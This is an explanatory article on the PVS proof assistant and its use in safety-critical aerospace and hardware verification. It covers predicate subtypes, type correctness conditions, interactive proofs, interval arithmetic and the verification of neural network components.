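# The PVS proof assistant in safety-critical systems and the verification of learned components

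## What is PVS, and why is it used for safety-critical systems?

PVS, the Prototype Verification System, is a program for describing systems precisely and proving theorems about them. An engineer uses its specification language to write down how a system behaves and what it must never do, then uses its interactive theorem prover to prove that the behaviour meets the requirement. SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, built PVS in the early 1990s and still maintains it. Its most prominent user is NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, where researchers apply it to aircraft and air traffic software.

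Formal verification means proving, as a mathematical theorem, that a mathematical model of a system meets a stated requirement. For example, *A Tutorial Introduction to PVS* (Crow, Owre and colleagues, 1995) models an electronic phone book as a function from names to numbers. Adding an entry produces a new phone book that is the same as the old one except at the name in question. The requirement is that anyone who adds a name with a number, and then looks the name up, gets that number back. A tester would try this on a handful of names, but the tutorial uses one prover command to prove it for every phone book, name and number.

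Failed proofs are useful too. Suppose the engineer also expects that adding a name and then deleting it leaves the phone book unchanged. This is false in this model if the name already had a number, because the addition overwrites the old number and the deletion removes the new one. Tests on new names would all pass, but any attempt at a proof gets stuck on the case where the name was already in the phone book.

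The theorem is about the model, however, and the model may be wrong. Crow and colleagues point out that a correct formal specification is no easier to write than a correct program. Formal verification reduces what engineers must trust from the behaviour of a whole program to the model, the requirement and the tool that checked the proof.

### What testing cannot reach

Why go to this trouble when one could simply test the software for longer? Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, answered with arithmetic. Both worked at NASA Langley. They took a typical demand on life-critical systems, a probability of failure of at most 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and a program that reads its inputs ten times a second, as a digital flight control system does. Ten hours then contain 360,000 inputs. If each input triggers a failure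 with probability p, the chance of at least one failure during the mission is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^360,000

and for P to stay at 10⁻⁹, p can be no larger than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. That is one bad input in 360 trillion.

Testing one copy of such a program at normal speed would take ten billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years, to produce a single failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce this to 114 years, but one failure is very weak evidence for a failure rate. Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the rate at which bugs disappear as programmers fix them. For one experimental program, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone have taken about 340,000 years. They also rejected having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, because the calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, and no feasible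 experiment can establish that at such low failure rates.

Their analysis also explains why proof might succeed here. Software does not wear out. It either meets its specification or does not, and the only randomness comes from the inputs it receives. A proof that covers all inputs therefore covers even the one in 360 trillion.

Tests can miss faults for reasons other than rarity. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip was found to divide certain numbers wrongly. The chip used SRT division, which works out a quotient digit by digit and looks each digit up in a table. According to Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, the method works only if every step keeps the running remainder within 8/3 of the divisor, and the calculation never recovers from a step that breaks this limit. Five entries in the Pentium's table should have held the digit 2 but returned 0. Pratt (2005),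 in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, put the error rate at one in 9 billion random double-precision divisions, or about one error per 75 minutes of continuous dividing. Random testing could therefore have readily found the fault, provided that someone had a reliable way to check the answers. Pratt, quoted by Edelman, explains that more deliberate tests could miss it because designers who think a table entry is unreachable will not write a test that reaches it.

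In *Modular Verification of SRT Division*, Rueß, Shankar and Srivas used PVS to verify an SRT division circuit, including its lookup table. According to Miner and Leathrum's *Verification of IEEE Compliant Subtractive Division Algorithms*, PVS automatically generates a requirement to prove that no calculation can reach a blank entry in the table. Miner and Leathrum then adapted the table to two other circuit designs, using PVS to find the entries that no longer met the requirements. They designed and verified each new table in less than three hours.

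### Theorem provers, model checkers and SMT solvers

PVS is an interactive theorem prover. A person chooses the main steps of a proof, and the program carries them out, checks them and fills in routine detail. A model checker needs much less help, because it automatically searches every state of a finite-state system for a violation of the requirement. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether any values make a single formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects true. To prove a requirement, a user gives the solver a formula that describes a violation. If the solver establishes that no values make the formula true, the requirement holds.

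Automation involves some loss of generality. Owre, Rushby and colleagues illustrate this in *A Tutorial on Using PVS for Hardware Verification* with a small processor that works on three instructions at a time, each at a different stage. Other researchers had used the design to benchmark model checkers, because widening the processor's data increases the number of states and shows how many states a checker can handle. Owre and colleagues left the data type unspecified in PVS, so their proof holds for every width. They obtained it mostly by repeating one automatic command.

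The three kinds of tool also work together. *PVS* (Owre, Rajan and colleagues) describes a model checker built into the prover, which a user can call for a single step of a longer proof. In one example, the model checker verified that a protocol stops two processes from using the same resource at once, and a proof by induction in PVS extended the result to any number of processes. PVS 7.1 similarly includes two generations of SRI's own SMT solver, Yices, as proof commands (Owre, 2020, *Announcing the release of PVS 7.1*).

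PVS uses higher-order logic. First-order logic allows statements about every object of some kind, such as every number or every aircraft. Higher-order logic also allows statements about every function and every property. The phone book theorem needs this because it covers all phone books, and the model represents each phone book as a function. A flight path is also a function, from time to position, so a guarantee that holds for every path an intruding aircraft might take is a statement about all such functions. PVS adds a rich system of types to this logic, including types restricted by a condition, such as "the numbers other than zero".

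No algorithm can settle every statement in a language as expressive as PVS's, so a person has to guide the proof. Owre and colleagues designed PVS to automate more than provers built on very small steps, such as Coq and HOL, but less than highly automatic ones such as Nqthm. They judged that the small-step provers put too much weight on the formal correctness of a proof and too little on its readability, and that the highly automatic ones produced theorems without giving enough attention to their proofs.

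### From HDM to version 8.1

SRI had been building verification tools for about twenty years before PVS. SRI's *Formal software methods* traces this work to the Hierarchical Development Methodology (HDM) of the 1970s, which the US National Security Agency sponsored because it needed software that nobody could subvert. A later system, Ehdm, became SRI's main, heavyweight tool. PVS, short for Prototype Verification System, began partly as a lightweight prototype for testing ideas for the next generation of Ehdm, and SRI paid for its development. SRI's history page dates PVS to the 1980s, which seems too early, at least for a publicly known system, since Sam Owre, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar first described it in print in 1992, at a conference on automated deduction.

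Before and during the work on PVS, its developers at SRI worked on verifying a model computing platform for life-critical digital flight control, designed to keep working when some of its parts fail. Owre, Rushby and colleagues (1995) write in *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* that this experience strongly influenced the system. Many of the published proofs that the group tried to check by machine turned out to be incorrect, as did one of the important algorithms, and the group's own specifications were often subtly wrong at the first attempt. They concluded that a verification system should be good at exposing errors as well as confirming their absence. This accounts for much of what is distinctive about PVS, above all its demanding type system.

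NASA Langley adopted PVS early and has continued to use it. Its formal methods team has taught free PVS courses, written extensions to the prover and, with SRI and others, built NASALib, a large public library of PVS mathematics. *Release of NASA PVS Library v7.1* (Kreinovich, 2020), a NASA announcement that Kreinovich forwarded to colleagues, describes an effort of more than three decades, which must include work from before PVS existed. NASA says it funds research on the prover itself because PVS is a key component of several of Langley's verification projects.

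PVS was free from the beginning, and its source code became open with version 4.0, which SRI (2006) released on 22 November 2006. SRI's Computer Science Laboratory maintains it. The current version is 8.1, which Masci (2026) named as the latest in May 2026 in *VSCode-PVS8 released, with native support for Apple Silicon chips*, announcing a new release of the extension for using PVS inside Visual Studio Code. SRI's *PVS Downloads* page still stops at version 7.1, so newcomers can easily pick up an old copy. The newer builds, for macOS and Linux, are in the project's code repository. SRI's *PVS Specification and Verification System*, also in the repository, still describes PVS as a research prototype more than thirty years after the first paper, although people use it to argue for the safety of aircraft.

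### Components that learn

People designed every system mentioned so far, and each part is there for a reason somebody could state. A growing number of systems also contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It might estimate an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image, or choose a steering command.

The learned component is usually a neural network, a function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W and adds another list of numbers b, giving Wx + b. Many networks then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the input to the next layer. Without a step like ReLU between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition. The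 weights start out random, so the outputs are useless until the network is trained. To train it, a program runs the network on inputs whose correct outputs are known and measures the error. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats the process many thousands or millions of times.

Engineers decide how many layers a network has, which examples it sees and how to measure its errors, but they don't choose the weights, which determine what the network does. Each entry in the Pentium's table had to keep the remainder within 8/3 of the divisor. This inequality was the designers' reason for the entry, and a proof could rely on it. A weight of 0.37 in a network's fourth layer has no such reason behind it. It has that value because, together with all the other weights, it helped reduce the error on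 the training examples.

A neural network is easy to write down in PVS, since multiplication, addition and taking the larger of two numbers are elementary mathematics. Proving that it works is harder, because a PVS proof normally follows the designer's argument for why the system works, and no designer had such an argument for a trained network. This raises the question of whether a method developed for designed algorithms can also cover learned ones.

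## How does the PVS language state what a system must do?

A PVS specification is a set of definitions and claims in mathematical logic. It looks a little like a program, but it doesn't have to be executable. *The Formal Semantics of PVS* (Owre and Shankar, 1997) describes a specification language as a way to express what a system computes rather than how. For example, a user can specify the smallest member of a set by stating that it belongs to the set and that no other member is smaller, without describing how to find it. A specification can also be incomplete and still support proofs about whatever it does describe.

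*PVS Language Reference* (Owre, Shankar and colleagues, 2001) describes the full language. According to SRI International's *PVS Documentation*, the old manuals are still accurate because PVS is mostly backward-compatible, but many newer features appear only in the release notes.

### Theories and types

PVS users divide a specification into theories. A theory is a named list of declarations. Each declaration introduces a type, constant, variable or formula and can refer only to earlier declarations. An IMPORTING line makes the contents of one theory available in another. Every theory automatically imports the prelude, a built-in library of numbers, sets, lists and basic facts about them.

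Every expression in PVS has a type, and a type is a set of values. Users build larger types out of smaller ones:

- `[real -> real]` is the type of functions from real numbers to real numbers.
- `[real, bool]` is a tuple type, whose values are pairs of a real number and a truth value.
- `[# range: real, rate: real #]` is a record type, which is like a tuple type except that its parts have names instead of positions.

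Types and constants in PVS can be uninterpreted, which means they are declared without a definition. For example, `names: TYPE` declares a type without specifying its members, and `n: int` declares an integer without specifying its value. A proof about `n` can use only the fact that it is an integer, so the result holds for every integer. This is how a single proof covered every data width in the processor example described earlier.

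A user who needs to assume more about an uninterpreted symbol can add an axiom, a formula that PVS accepts without proof. Axioms are risky because two of them may contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. Crow and colleagues give an example from their phone book. Functions in PVS must return a value for every input, so the first version of the book reserves one special number to mean "this name has no number". Suppose someone adds the axiom that a name always has a genuine number after a number is added for it. Nothing prevents a user from adding the special number itself, so this axiom and the others together make it possible to prove that true equals false. Definitions are safer because PVS checks that a definition cannot introduce a contradiction.

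Theories can take parameters, which makes them reusable. An ASSUMING clause lists what must be true of the parameters. The following theory is about an aircraft that moves along a line and never exceeds a given speed:

```
speed_limit [vmax: posreal, pos: [nonneg_real -> real]]: THEORY
BEGIN
  ASSUMING
    s, t: VAR nonneg_real
    limited: ASSUMPTION abs(pos(t) - pos(s)) <= vmax * abs(t - s)
  ENDASSUMING

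  reach: LEMMA
    FORALL (u: nonneg_real): abs(pos(u) - pos(0)) <= vmax * u
END speed_limit
```

The parameters are a maximum speed, `vmax`, and a flight path, `pos`. Inside the theory, a proof can use the assumption like an axiom. The lemma follows by setting one of the two times to zero. Anyone who imports the theory must prove the assumption for their own maximum speed and path. For a path of `200 * t` and a limit of 250, they must show that |200t − 200s| is at most 250|t − s|, which is true. With a limit of 150, the assumption is false, so they cannot rely on the lemma.

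### Types with a condition

Division is a problem for a logic in which every function must return a value, since nothing divided by zero makes sense. PVS solves it with a predicate subtype, which is a type made of those elements of another type that satisfy a stated condition. The non-zero real numbers are

```
{x: real | x /= 0}
```

where `/=` means "is not equal to". PVS declares division as a function that takes a real number and a non-zero real number. It therefore has a value for all its permitted inputs, and dividing by zero is a type error, like adding a number to a truth value.

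The condition can be any statement that PVS can express, so typechecking is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do all of it. If S is any statement that does not mention x, the type `{x: int | S}` contains every integer when S is true and nothing when S is false. An algorithm that could always tell whether 0 belongs to such a type could therefore decide whether any statement in the language is true, which no algorithm can do.

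The designers of most programming languages avoid this by allowing only types that a compiler can check. PVS instead does the routine part of typechecking by algorithm and turns the rest into theorems for the user to prove. It calls these theorems type correctness conditions, or TCCs. Shankar, in *Specification and Proof with PVS*, gives the formula

```
x /= y IMPLIES (x + y)/(x - y) /= 0
```

for which PVS generates the TCC

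```
FORALL (x, y: real): x /= y IMPLIES (x - y) /= 0
```

The TCC includes the condition `x /= y` because the division matters only when that condition holds. PVS proves this TCC automatically, as it does many others. Proving a TCC shows only that a formula makes sense, not that it is true. Shankar's formula is false, since x + y is zero when x is 1 and y is −1.

PVS generates several kinds of TCC. The main ones are:

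| Kind | When PVS generates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subtype | An expression might not satisfy the condition of the type that its position demands | Dividing by x − y requires a proof that x − y is not zero |
| Termination | A function calls itself | If `factorial(x)` calls `factorial(x - 1)`, the user must prove that x − 1 is less than x |
| Existence | A user declares a constant without defining it | Declaring an unspecified even number requires a proof that even numbers exist |
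| Assuming | A user imports a theory that has an ASSUMING clause | Importing a theory of groups for addition requires a proof that x + 0 = x |

A user can put off proving a TCC and carry on working. PVS keeps a list of unproved TCCs and marks every theorem that depends on one as incomplete, even if the theorem's own proof is finished. An unproved TCC may be true but hard to prove, or it may be false because the specification contains a mistake.

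### Time to closest approach

Suppose two aircraft are 1,000 metres apart and the distance between them is shrinking by 50 metres per second. Engineers call the distance the range and its rate of change the range rate, which is negative when the aircraft are getting closer. A simple estimate of the time to closest approach is minus the range divided by the range rate. In PVS, a first attempt might be:

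```
closest_approach: THEORY
BEGIN
  tau(r: nonneg_real, v: real): real = -r / v
END closest_approach
```

The first line names the theory, and BEGIN and END enclose its contents. The middle line defines the function `tau`. It takes a range `r`, which cannot be negative, and a range rate `v`, which can be any real number, and returns the real number given by the formula after the equals sign.

The definition divides by `v`, so PVS generates a subtype TCC:

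```
tau_TCC1: OBLIGATION FORALL (v: real): v /= 0
```

This requires a proof that no real number is zero, which is false. The exception is a real situation. Two aircraft flying side by side at the same speed have a range rate of zero, and the formula gives no answer for them. It also gives a negative time for aircraft that are moving apart. The formula is useful only for aircraft that are closing, and a subtype can state this:

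```
closest_approach: THEORY
BEGIN
  closing: TYPE = {v: real | v < 0} CONTAINING -50

  closing_nonzero: JUDGEMENT closing SUBTYPE_OF nonzero_real

  tau(r: nonneg_real, v: closing): nonneg_real = -r / v

  example: LEMMA tau(1000, -50) = 20
END closest_approach
```

The declaration of `closing` defines the type of all negative real numbers. The CONTAINING clause gives −50 as a member, which shows that the type is not empty.

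The next line is a judgement, a fact about types that the user proves once so that the typechecker can use it from then on. Here the fact is that every closing rate is a non-zero real number. The judgement generates a small, easily proved TCC, that every number below zero differs from zero. Without it, PVS would generate much the same TCC for the division in `tau` and for every other division by a closing rate.

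The new definition of `tau` accepts only closing rates, so the unprovable TCC is gone. The result type now excludes negative times, so PVS requires a proof that −r / v is never negative. This is true because −r is at most zero and v is below zero.

The last line is a claim about the two aircraft in the example. The estimate is −1000 / −50 = 20 seconds.

Whoever uses `tau` must now rule out a zero range rate. If they apply `tau` to a rate that might not be negative, PVS generates a TCC at that point. They can satisfy it by testing the rate first, as in `IF v < 0 THEN tau(r, v) ELSE ...`, because PVS takes the test into account when it generates the TCC.

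None of this shows that the formula is the right one. The formula is exact when the aircraft fly straight at each other at constant speed. If the second aircraft, seen from the first, is also moving sideways at 50 metres per second, the range is still 1,000 metres and the range rate is still −50 metres per second, so `tau` is still 20 seconds. But the aircraft are closest after 10 seconds, at about 707 metres apart, and after 20 seconds they are 1,000 metres apart again. The TCCs and the lemma are all true, but a warning system that relied on `tau` would predict the closest approach 10 seconds too late. The types don't record units either, so nothing stops someone from entering the range in feet.

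### Dependent types

In PVS, the type of one value can depend on another value. *Subtypes for Specifications* (Rushby and Owre, 1998) gives the example of an employee record with fields for age and years employed. The type of years employed is the whole numbers from zero up to the employee's age, which rules out a 30-year-old with 40 years of service. The type of a function's result can likewise depend on its inputs. For example, the remainder after dividing by d has the type of natural numbers less than d.

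Dependent types can also prevent subtler problems. Rushby and Owre model a stack, a pile where one can add or remove items only at the top, as a record of a size and an infinite array. Two stacks with the same three items could then count as different because their arrays differ beyond the third position. Even the simple claim that adding an item and then removing it restores the original stack becomes awkward to state. Letting the array's type depend on the size solves this, because a stack of size three then has an array with exactly three positions.

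### Recursion and datatypes

Some functions are easiest to define recursively, that is, in terms of themselves, but such a definition can contain a contradiction. If PVS accepted a function with bad(x) = bad(x) + 1, subtracting bad(x) from both sides would prove that 0 = 1. A user who defines a recursive function must therefore provide a measure, a quantity that gets smaller with every recursive call. The measure cannot shrink forever, so the calls must end.

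Many recursive functions work on lists, trees and similar structures, which PVS calls abstract datatypes. A flight plan is a simple example. It is either finished or consists of one leg followed by the rest of the plan:

```
flight_plan: DATATYPE
BEGIN
  finished: finished?
  leg(distance: posreal, rest: flight_plan): leg?
END flight_plan
```

`finished` and `leg` are the two ways to construct a plan. `finished?` and `leg?` test which kind a plan is, and `distance` and `rest` extract the parts of a leg. From these lines, PVS generates the basic axioms about flight plans, including an induction rule that a property holds for every plan if it holds for the finished plan and adding a leg always preserves it. PVS generates these axioms in a standard form that cannot introduce a contradiction, which makes them safer than handwritten axioms.

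The total length of a plan is then:

```
total(p: flight_plan): RECURSIVE nonneg_real =
  CASES p OF
    finished: 0,
    leg(d, q): d + total(q)
  ENDCASES
MEASURE p BY <<
```

CASES gives one answer for each kind of plan. The symbol `<<` means "is a smaller part of", and PVS defines it automatically for every datatype. The termination TCC requires a proof that the rest of a plan is a smaller part of the whole plan, which is true.

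Subtypes also prevent misuse of datatypes. `rest` applies only to plans with at least one leg. If someone writes `rest(rest(p))` knowing only that `p` has at least one leg, PVS generates a TCC that `rest(p)` also has at least one leg. This is false if `p` has only one leg.

Sometimes a function's result type makes its termination provable. Shankar illustrates this with the well-known 91 function, as do Owre and colleagues. The function returns i − 10 if i is greater than 100, and otherwise applies itself twice to i + 11. The second application acts on the result of the first, so proving that the recursion ends requires knowing what the function returns. The result type supplies this by stating that the function returns 91 for every i up to 100. The termination proof can then use this fact, while a separate TCC requires a proof that the definition has the stated result.

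PVS also supports tables, which engineers often use to write requirements. It generates TCCs to check that the conditions in the column headings never overlap and together cover every case. Blank entries generate another TCC, which Miner and Leathrum relied on when they adapted the division tables.

### An unknown controller

An uninterpreted function can stand for a component that nobody has built yet, or whose inner workings nobody understands. Suppose that a controller must tell one of the two aircraft how fast to climb. The aircraft can climb at no more than 10 metres per second, and it should gain at least 100 metres by the estimated time of closest approach. One could add this declaration to the theory above:

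```
climb: [r: nonneg_real, v: closing ->
          {c: real | c <= 10 AND c * tau(r, v) >= 100}]
```

The specification introduces a function without defining it. The function takes a range and a closing rate and returns a number c that meets both conditions, since the height gained is the climb rate multiplied by the time.

A declaration like this could be as dangerous as a bad axiom. If no such function exists, assuming that one does leads to a contradiction. PVS therefore generates an existence TCC:

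```
climb_TCC1: OBLIGATION
  EXISTS (x: [r: nonneg_real, v: closing ->
               {c: real | c <= 10 AND c * tau(r, v) >= 100}]): TRUE
```

This one is false because at a range of 250 metres and a rate of −50 metres per second, only 5 seconds remain, so the aircraft would have to climb at 20 metres per second. No controller could meet this specification.

The engineer could demand less height, assume a more powerful aircraft, or require the controller to act only when there is enough time. The third option needs another subtype:

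```
early(r: nonneg_real): TYPE = {v: closing | tau(r, v) >= 10}

climb: [r: nonneg_real, v: early(r) ->
          {c: real | c <= 10 AND c * tau(r, v) >= 100}]
```

Now at least 10 seconds always remain, so the user can prove the existence TCC by naming the function that always returns 10. In the original example, with 20 seconds left, any climb rate from 5 to 10 metres per second would work.

Any theorem that uses `climb` now holds for every function of this type. The controller could be a formula, a lookup table or a neural network, as long as someone separately proves that it meets the conditions. The existence TCC shows only that some function meets them, possibly one as crude as "always climb at full speed", so it doesn't help prove that a particular controller does.

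### What subtypes catch and what they cost

Rushby and Owre's main argument for predicate subtypes is that the subtypes expose mistakes. Their main example is a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers. An obvious axiom states that the result belongs to the set and is no larger than any other member. This axiom is contradictory because the empty set has no members. PVS does not detect this contradiction in the axiom. But if the user declares in the function's type that the result belongs to the set, PVS generates an existence TCC that cannot be proved. Restricting the function to non-empty sets solves the problem.

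Next they define the largest member in the same way. This fails too, because the set of all natural numbers has no largest member. The mistake stays hidden if the result type requires only that the result be a member of the set. The TCC becomes false only when the user moves the whole requirement from the axiom into the type. They then generalise the smallest member to any type with an ordering that cannot descend for ever. The proof gets stuck on two items that are neither equal nor ordered relative to each other, so the definition needs a stricter kind of ordering.

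Thus three versions of a very simple idea were wrong, and trying to prove a TCC exposed each mistake. The examples also show that a TCC can catch only errors that conflict with the types the author wrote. Rushby and Owre say they have seen the same benefit in larger specifications, though they designed PVS and so are not neutral. They also cite a report from outside SRI that a similar but more limited check for Z, another specification language, had found errors in every specification it was tried on.

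Subtypes are also a convenient way to state an invariant, a property that must always hold. In a later version of the phone book, no two people may share a number. When the type of phone books includes this condition, PVS automatically generates a TCC for every function that changes a book. Without the subtype, users would have to work out these proof obligations by hand, and might forget one. Subtypes can also help with proofs. If a fact is part of a function's type, the prover can use it wherever the function appears. Otherwise, a user often has to find the right axiom and apply it explicitly.

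The most obvious drawback is the number of TCCs. PVS drops those that follow from earlier ones in the same theory, and judgements prevent many more. The rest need proofs, some of which require a person's work. New TCCs can also appear during a proof, when the user supplies a value that must satisfy some condition.

PVS also rejects some true formulas. It checks formulas from left to right, so it accepts "x = y, or (x − y)/(y − x) = −1" but generates a false TCC if the two halves are reversed. Rushby and Owre considered making PVS accept either order, but decided against it for simplicity and speed.

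Subtypes also make some proofs harder to automate. According to Owre and colleagues, the prover does not automatically rewrite expressions inside types, so the user has to deal with these explicitly. They also warn about conversions, functions that PVS inserts automatically when types do not match. A conversion can let a specification pass the typechecker with an unintended meaning, and the message reporting the conversion is easy to overlook.

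In a simply typed prover such as Isabelle/HOL, types cannot express conditions like "not zero", so an algorithm can do all the typechecking and there are no TCCs. Division by zero must then have some value, and Isabelle/HOL sets it to 0. With that convention, the first version of `tau` would typecheck, and two aircraft flying side by side would have a time to closest approach of 0 seconds. The user could still add the condition to each theorem, but the prover would not require it.

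Provers with full dependent types, such as Coq and Lean, can express the same conditions as PVS. A member of a subtype is then a pair of a value and a proof that the value meets the condition. The typechecker only has to check the supplied proof, which an algorithm can do, but users must carry the proofs inside their expressions. Lean's main mathematical library avoids this for division by setting x/0 to 0, as Isabelle/HOL does. In PVS, −50 is itself a member of both `real` and `closing`, and the proof of membership is kept separately.

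Rushby and Owre named four systems besides PVS that support predicate subtypes, including Nuprl, an older prover from Cornell University. Owre and Shankar's later *A Brief Overview of PVS* (2008) therefore overstates slightly when it lists predicate subtypes first among the features unique to PVS. PVS differs from Nuprl in using an algorithm for ordinary typechecking and leaving only the TCCs to the prover, whereas Nuprl relies on theorem proving for all typechecking.

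## How is a PVS proof made, and how far can it be trusted?

PVS users prove lemmas and TCCs in the same interactive prover. They type a command, the prover replaces the current goal with simpler ones, and they continue until no goals remain.

### Goals and commands

PVS displays a goal as a sequent, which has assumptions above a line and conclusions below it. Proving the sequent means showing that at least one conclusion follows from the assumptions. Take a warning system that must raise an alert whenever another aircraft is near. If an aircraft is near and the system follows this rule, there must be an alert. The proof of this claim starts with one conclusion and no assumptions:

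```
  |-------
{1}   (near AND (near IMPLIES alert)) IMPLIES alert
```

The command `(flatten)` moves everything the claim takes for granted above the line:

```
{-1}  near
{-2}  near IMPLIES alert
  |-------
{1}   alert
```

Assumptions have negative numbers and conclusions have positive ones. Curly brackets mark formulas that have just changed, and square brackets mark the rest. The rule in −2 holds if there is an alert or if no aircraft is near, so `(split)` produces a goal for each case. The first is

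```
{-1}  alert
[-2]  near
  |-------
[1]   alert
```

and the second is

```
[-1]  near
  |-------
{1}   near
[2]   alert
```

In the second goal, the assumption that no aircraft is near has become the conclusion `near`. This step is valid because proving that B follows from "not A" is the same as proving "A or B". Each goal now has a formula that appears both above and below the line, so PVS closes both goals automatically and the proof is finished.

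Claims about all numbers usually need induction. Suppose an aircraft climbs 1 metre in the first second, 2 metres in the next, 3 in the one after, and so on. Its height after n seconds is n(n + 1)/2:

```
height(n: nat): RECURSIVE nat =
  IF n = 0 THEN 0 ELSE n + height(n - 1) ENDIF
MEASURE n

height_formula: LEMMA
  FORALL (n: nat): height(n) = (n * (n + 1)) / 2
```

Shankar proves the same theorem, under another name, in his PVS course. The command `(induct "n")` produces two goals. The first is the formula for zero seconds:

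```
  |-------
{1}   height(0) = (0 * (0 + 1)) / 2
```

`(expand "height")` replaces `height` with its definition and simplifies the result:

```
  |-------
{1}   0 = 0 / 2
```

`(assert)`, which simplifies a goal and applies PVS's built-in arithmetic, closes this one. The second goal is that if the formula holds after j seconds, it also holds a second later:

```
  |-------
{1}   FORALL (j: nat):
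        height(j) = (j * (j + 1)) / 2 IMPLIES
          height(j + 1) = ((j + 1) * (j + 1 + 1)) / 2
```

To prove something for every j, it is enough to prove it for one arbitrary number about which nothing else is known. Logicians call this step skolemisation. `(skosimp)` performs it, naming the arbitrary number `j!1`, and then flattens the goal:

```
{-1}  height(j!1) = (j!1 * (j!1 + 1)) / 2
  |-------
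{1}   height(j!1 + 1) = ((j!1 + 1) * (j!1 + 1 + 1)) / 2
```

`(expand "height" +)` expands the definition below the line only and multiplies out the right-hand side. The assumption stays the same. In ordinary notation, with j for `j!1`, the conclusion is now

height(j) + j + 1 = (j² + 3j + 2)/2.

A final `(assert)` uses the assumption to replace height(j) with j(j + 1)/2. This makes the two sides equal, and the proof is complete.

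To prove that a value with some property exists, the user normally has to supply one with the command `inst`. PVS can guess simple values by matching patterns, but a proof often depends on a choice that only a person would think of. The command `case` also needs such a choice. It takes any statement from the user and splits the proof into one goal that assumes the statement and another in which the user must prove either the statement or the original goal without it.

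### Decision procedures and strategies

`assert` does arithmetic using decision procedures, which are algorithms that can settle every question of a particular kind. The PVS procedures cover equality and linear arithmetic, in which variables may be added, compared and multiplied by constants but not by each other. For example, given that f(f(f(a))) = f(a), `assert` proves that applying f five times to a also gives f(a). It doesn't need a definition of f, so it is useful for the uninterpreted functions described in the previous section.

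Products of variables are harder. The induction proof contains j × j, but it works if one treats the product as a single unknown. When that isn't enough, users can apply lemmas from the prelude, such as the rule that, for positive y, z/y < x exactly when z < xy.

A strategy is a program that combines proof commands. For example, `prop` first tries `flatten`. If this changes the goal, `prop` starts again on the result. If not, it tries `split` and starts again on each new goal. It stops when neither command has any effect. `ground` does the same but finishes with `assert`. Users can write their own strategies in the same small language. A badly written strategy may run for a long time or leave goals unproved, but it cannot prove anything that the underlying commands could not.

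The best-known strategy is `grind`, which repeatedly expands definitions, skolemises, guesses values for quantified variables, splits cases and calls the decision procedures. It does not set up an induction, but the related `induct-and-simplify` does, and it proves the height formula in one command.

When `grind` fails, the goal it leaves behind can be informative. Shankar applies `grind` to an algorithm meant to stop two processes, P and Q, from using a resource at the same time. Each process is asleep, waiting or using the resource, and the variable `turn` determines which goes first. One strategy reduces the claim to 11 goals, which together state that it holds at the start and that each possible step preserves it. `grind` cannot prove a goal in which Q is using the resource, P is waiting, and `turn` allows P to enter. Nothing is left below the line, so the proof could only be finished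 by showing that the assumptions contradict each other, and they do not.

The algorithm is correct because it can never reach that state, but the claim was too weak to rule the state out. Shankar replaces it with a stronger one: P uses the resource only if `turn` favours P or Q is asleep, and likewise for Q. The same two strategies prove the stronger claim without further help, and the original claim follows from it. Since the algorithm has finitely many states, PVS's model checker can also prove the original claim directly. For systems with infinitely many states, a person usually has to find the stronger claim.

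### Proofs about real numbers

Aerospace proofs are full of trigonometry and awkward constants, which the built-in procedures do not cover. One example comes from AILS (Airborne Information for Lateral Spacing), a NASA algorithm that warns of collisions between aircraft approaching parallel runways. Its verification relied on the fact that an aircraft flying at 250 knots and banked at 35 degrees turns by between 3 and 3.1 degrees per second. The turn rate is

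(g / v) × tan 35° = (9.8 / 128.5) × 0.700 = 0.0534 radians per second,

or about 3.06 degrees per second. According to Daumas, Lester and Muñoz (2007), in *Verified Real Number Calculations*, a direct proof takes about a page and several trigonometric identities. The original verification avoided this by stating several formulas of this kind as axioms. A calculator would have confirmed them, but calculators round their results, and a single axiom that was slightly false could have made false theorems provable.

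Daumas and colleagues built a library that turned such axioms into theorems. Its strategy `numerical` now proves the turn-rate formula in one command. It uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that contains it. The endpoints are fractions, so there is no rounding. Series provide the intervals for functions such as sine. For positive x, sin x lies between x − x³/6 and x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, and more terms give tighter bounds. The library also contains a proved rule for each operation. For subtraction, if x is in [a, b] and y is in [c, d], then x − y is in [a − d, b − c]. If the interval calculated for the turn rate lies inside [3, 3.1], so does the true turn rate.

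The intervals can be much too wide. Take x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1, whose true range is 0 to 1/4. Interval arithmetic gives

1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1], and [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1].

The upper bound is four times too high because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, as if x could be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second. Cutting the interval into pieces helps. For x in [0, 1/2], 1 − x is in [1/2, 1] and the product is in [0, 1/2]. The other half gives the same result, so the upper bound falls to 1/2. More pieces bring it closer to 1/4:

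| Number of pieces | Calculated range of x(1 − x) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 to 3/8 |
| 16 | 0 to 9/32 |

With an even number n of equal pieces, the upper bound is 1/4 + 1/(2n), so it approaches 1/4 but never reaches it. With more variables, the pieces combine into boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of five variables into sixteen pieces makes over a million boxes. This growth is a serious obstacle for functions with many inputs, such as neural networks.

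Daumas and colleagues reduce the problem by rewriting the expression as a Taylor expansion around the middle of the interval. For x(1 − x), this gives 1/4 − (x − 1/2)². Because x now occurs only once, interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 1/4. They also tested the method on a polynomial that approximates the arctangent between −1/30 and 1/30. With subdivision alone, proving that the error is at most 2⁻⁸ took 18 pieces, and proving a bound of 2⁻²⁰ would take about 70,000. With a second-degree Taylor expansion, the 2⁻²⁰ bound took five pieces.

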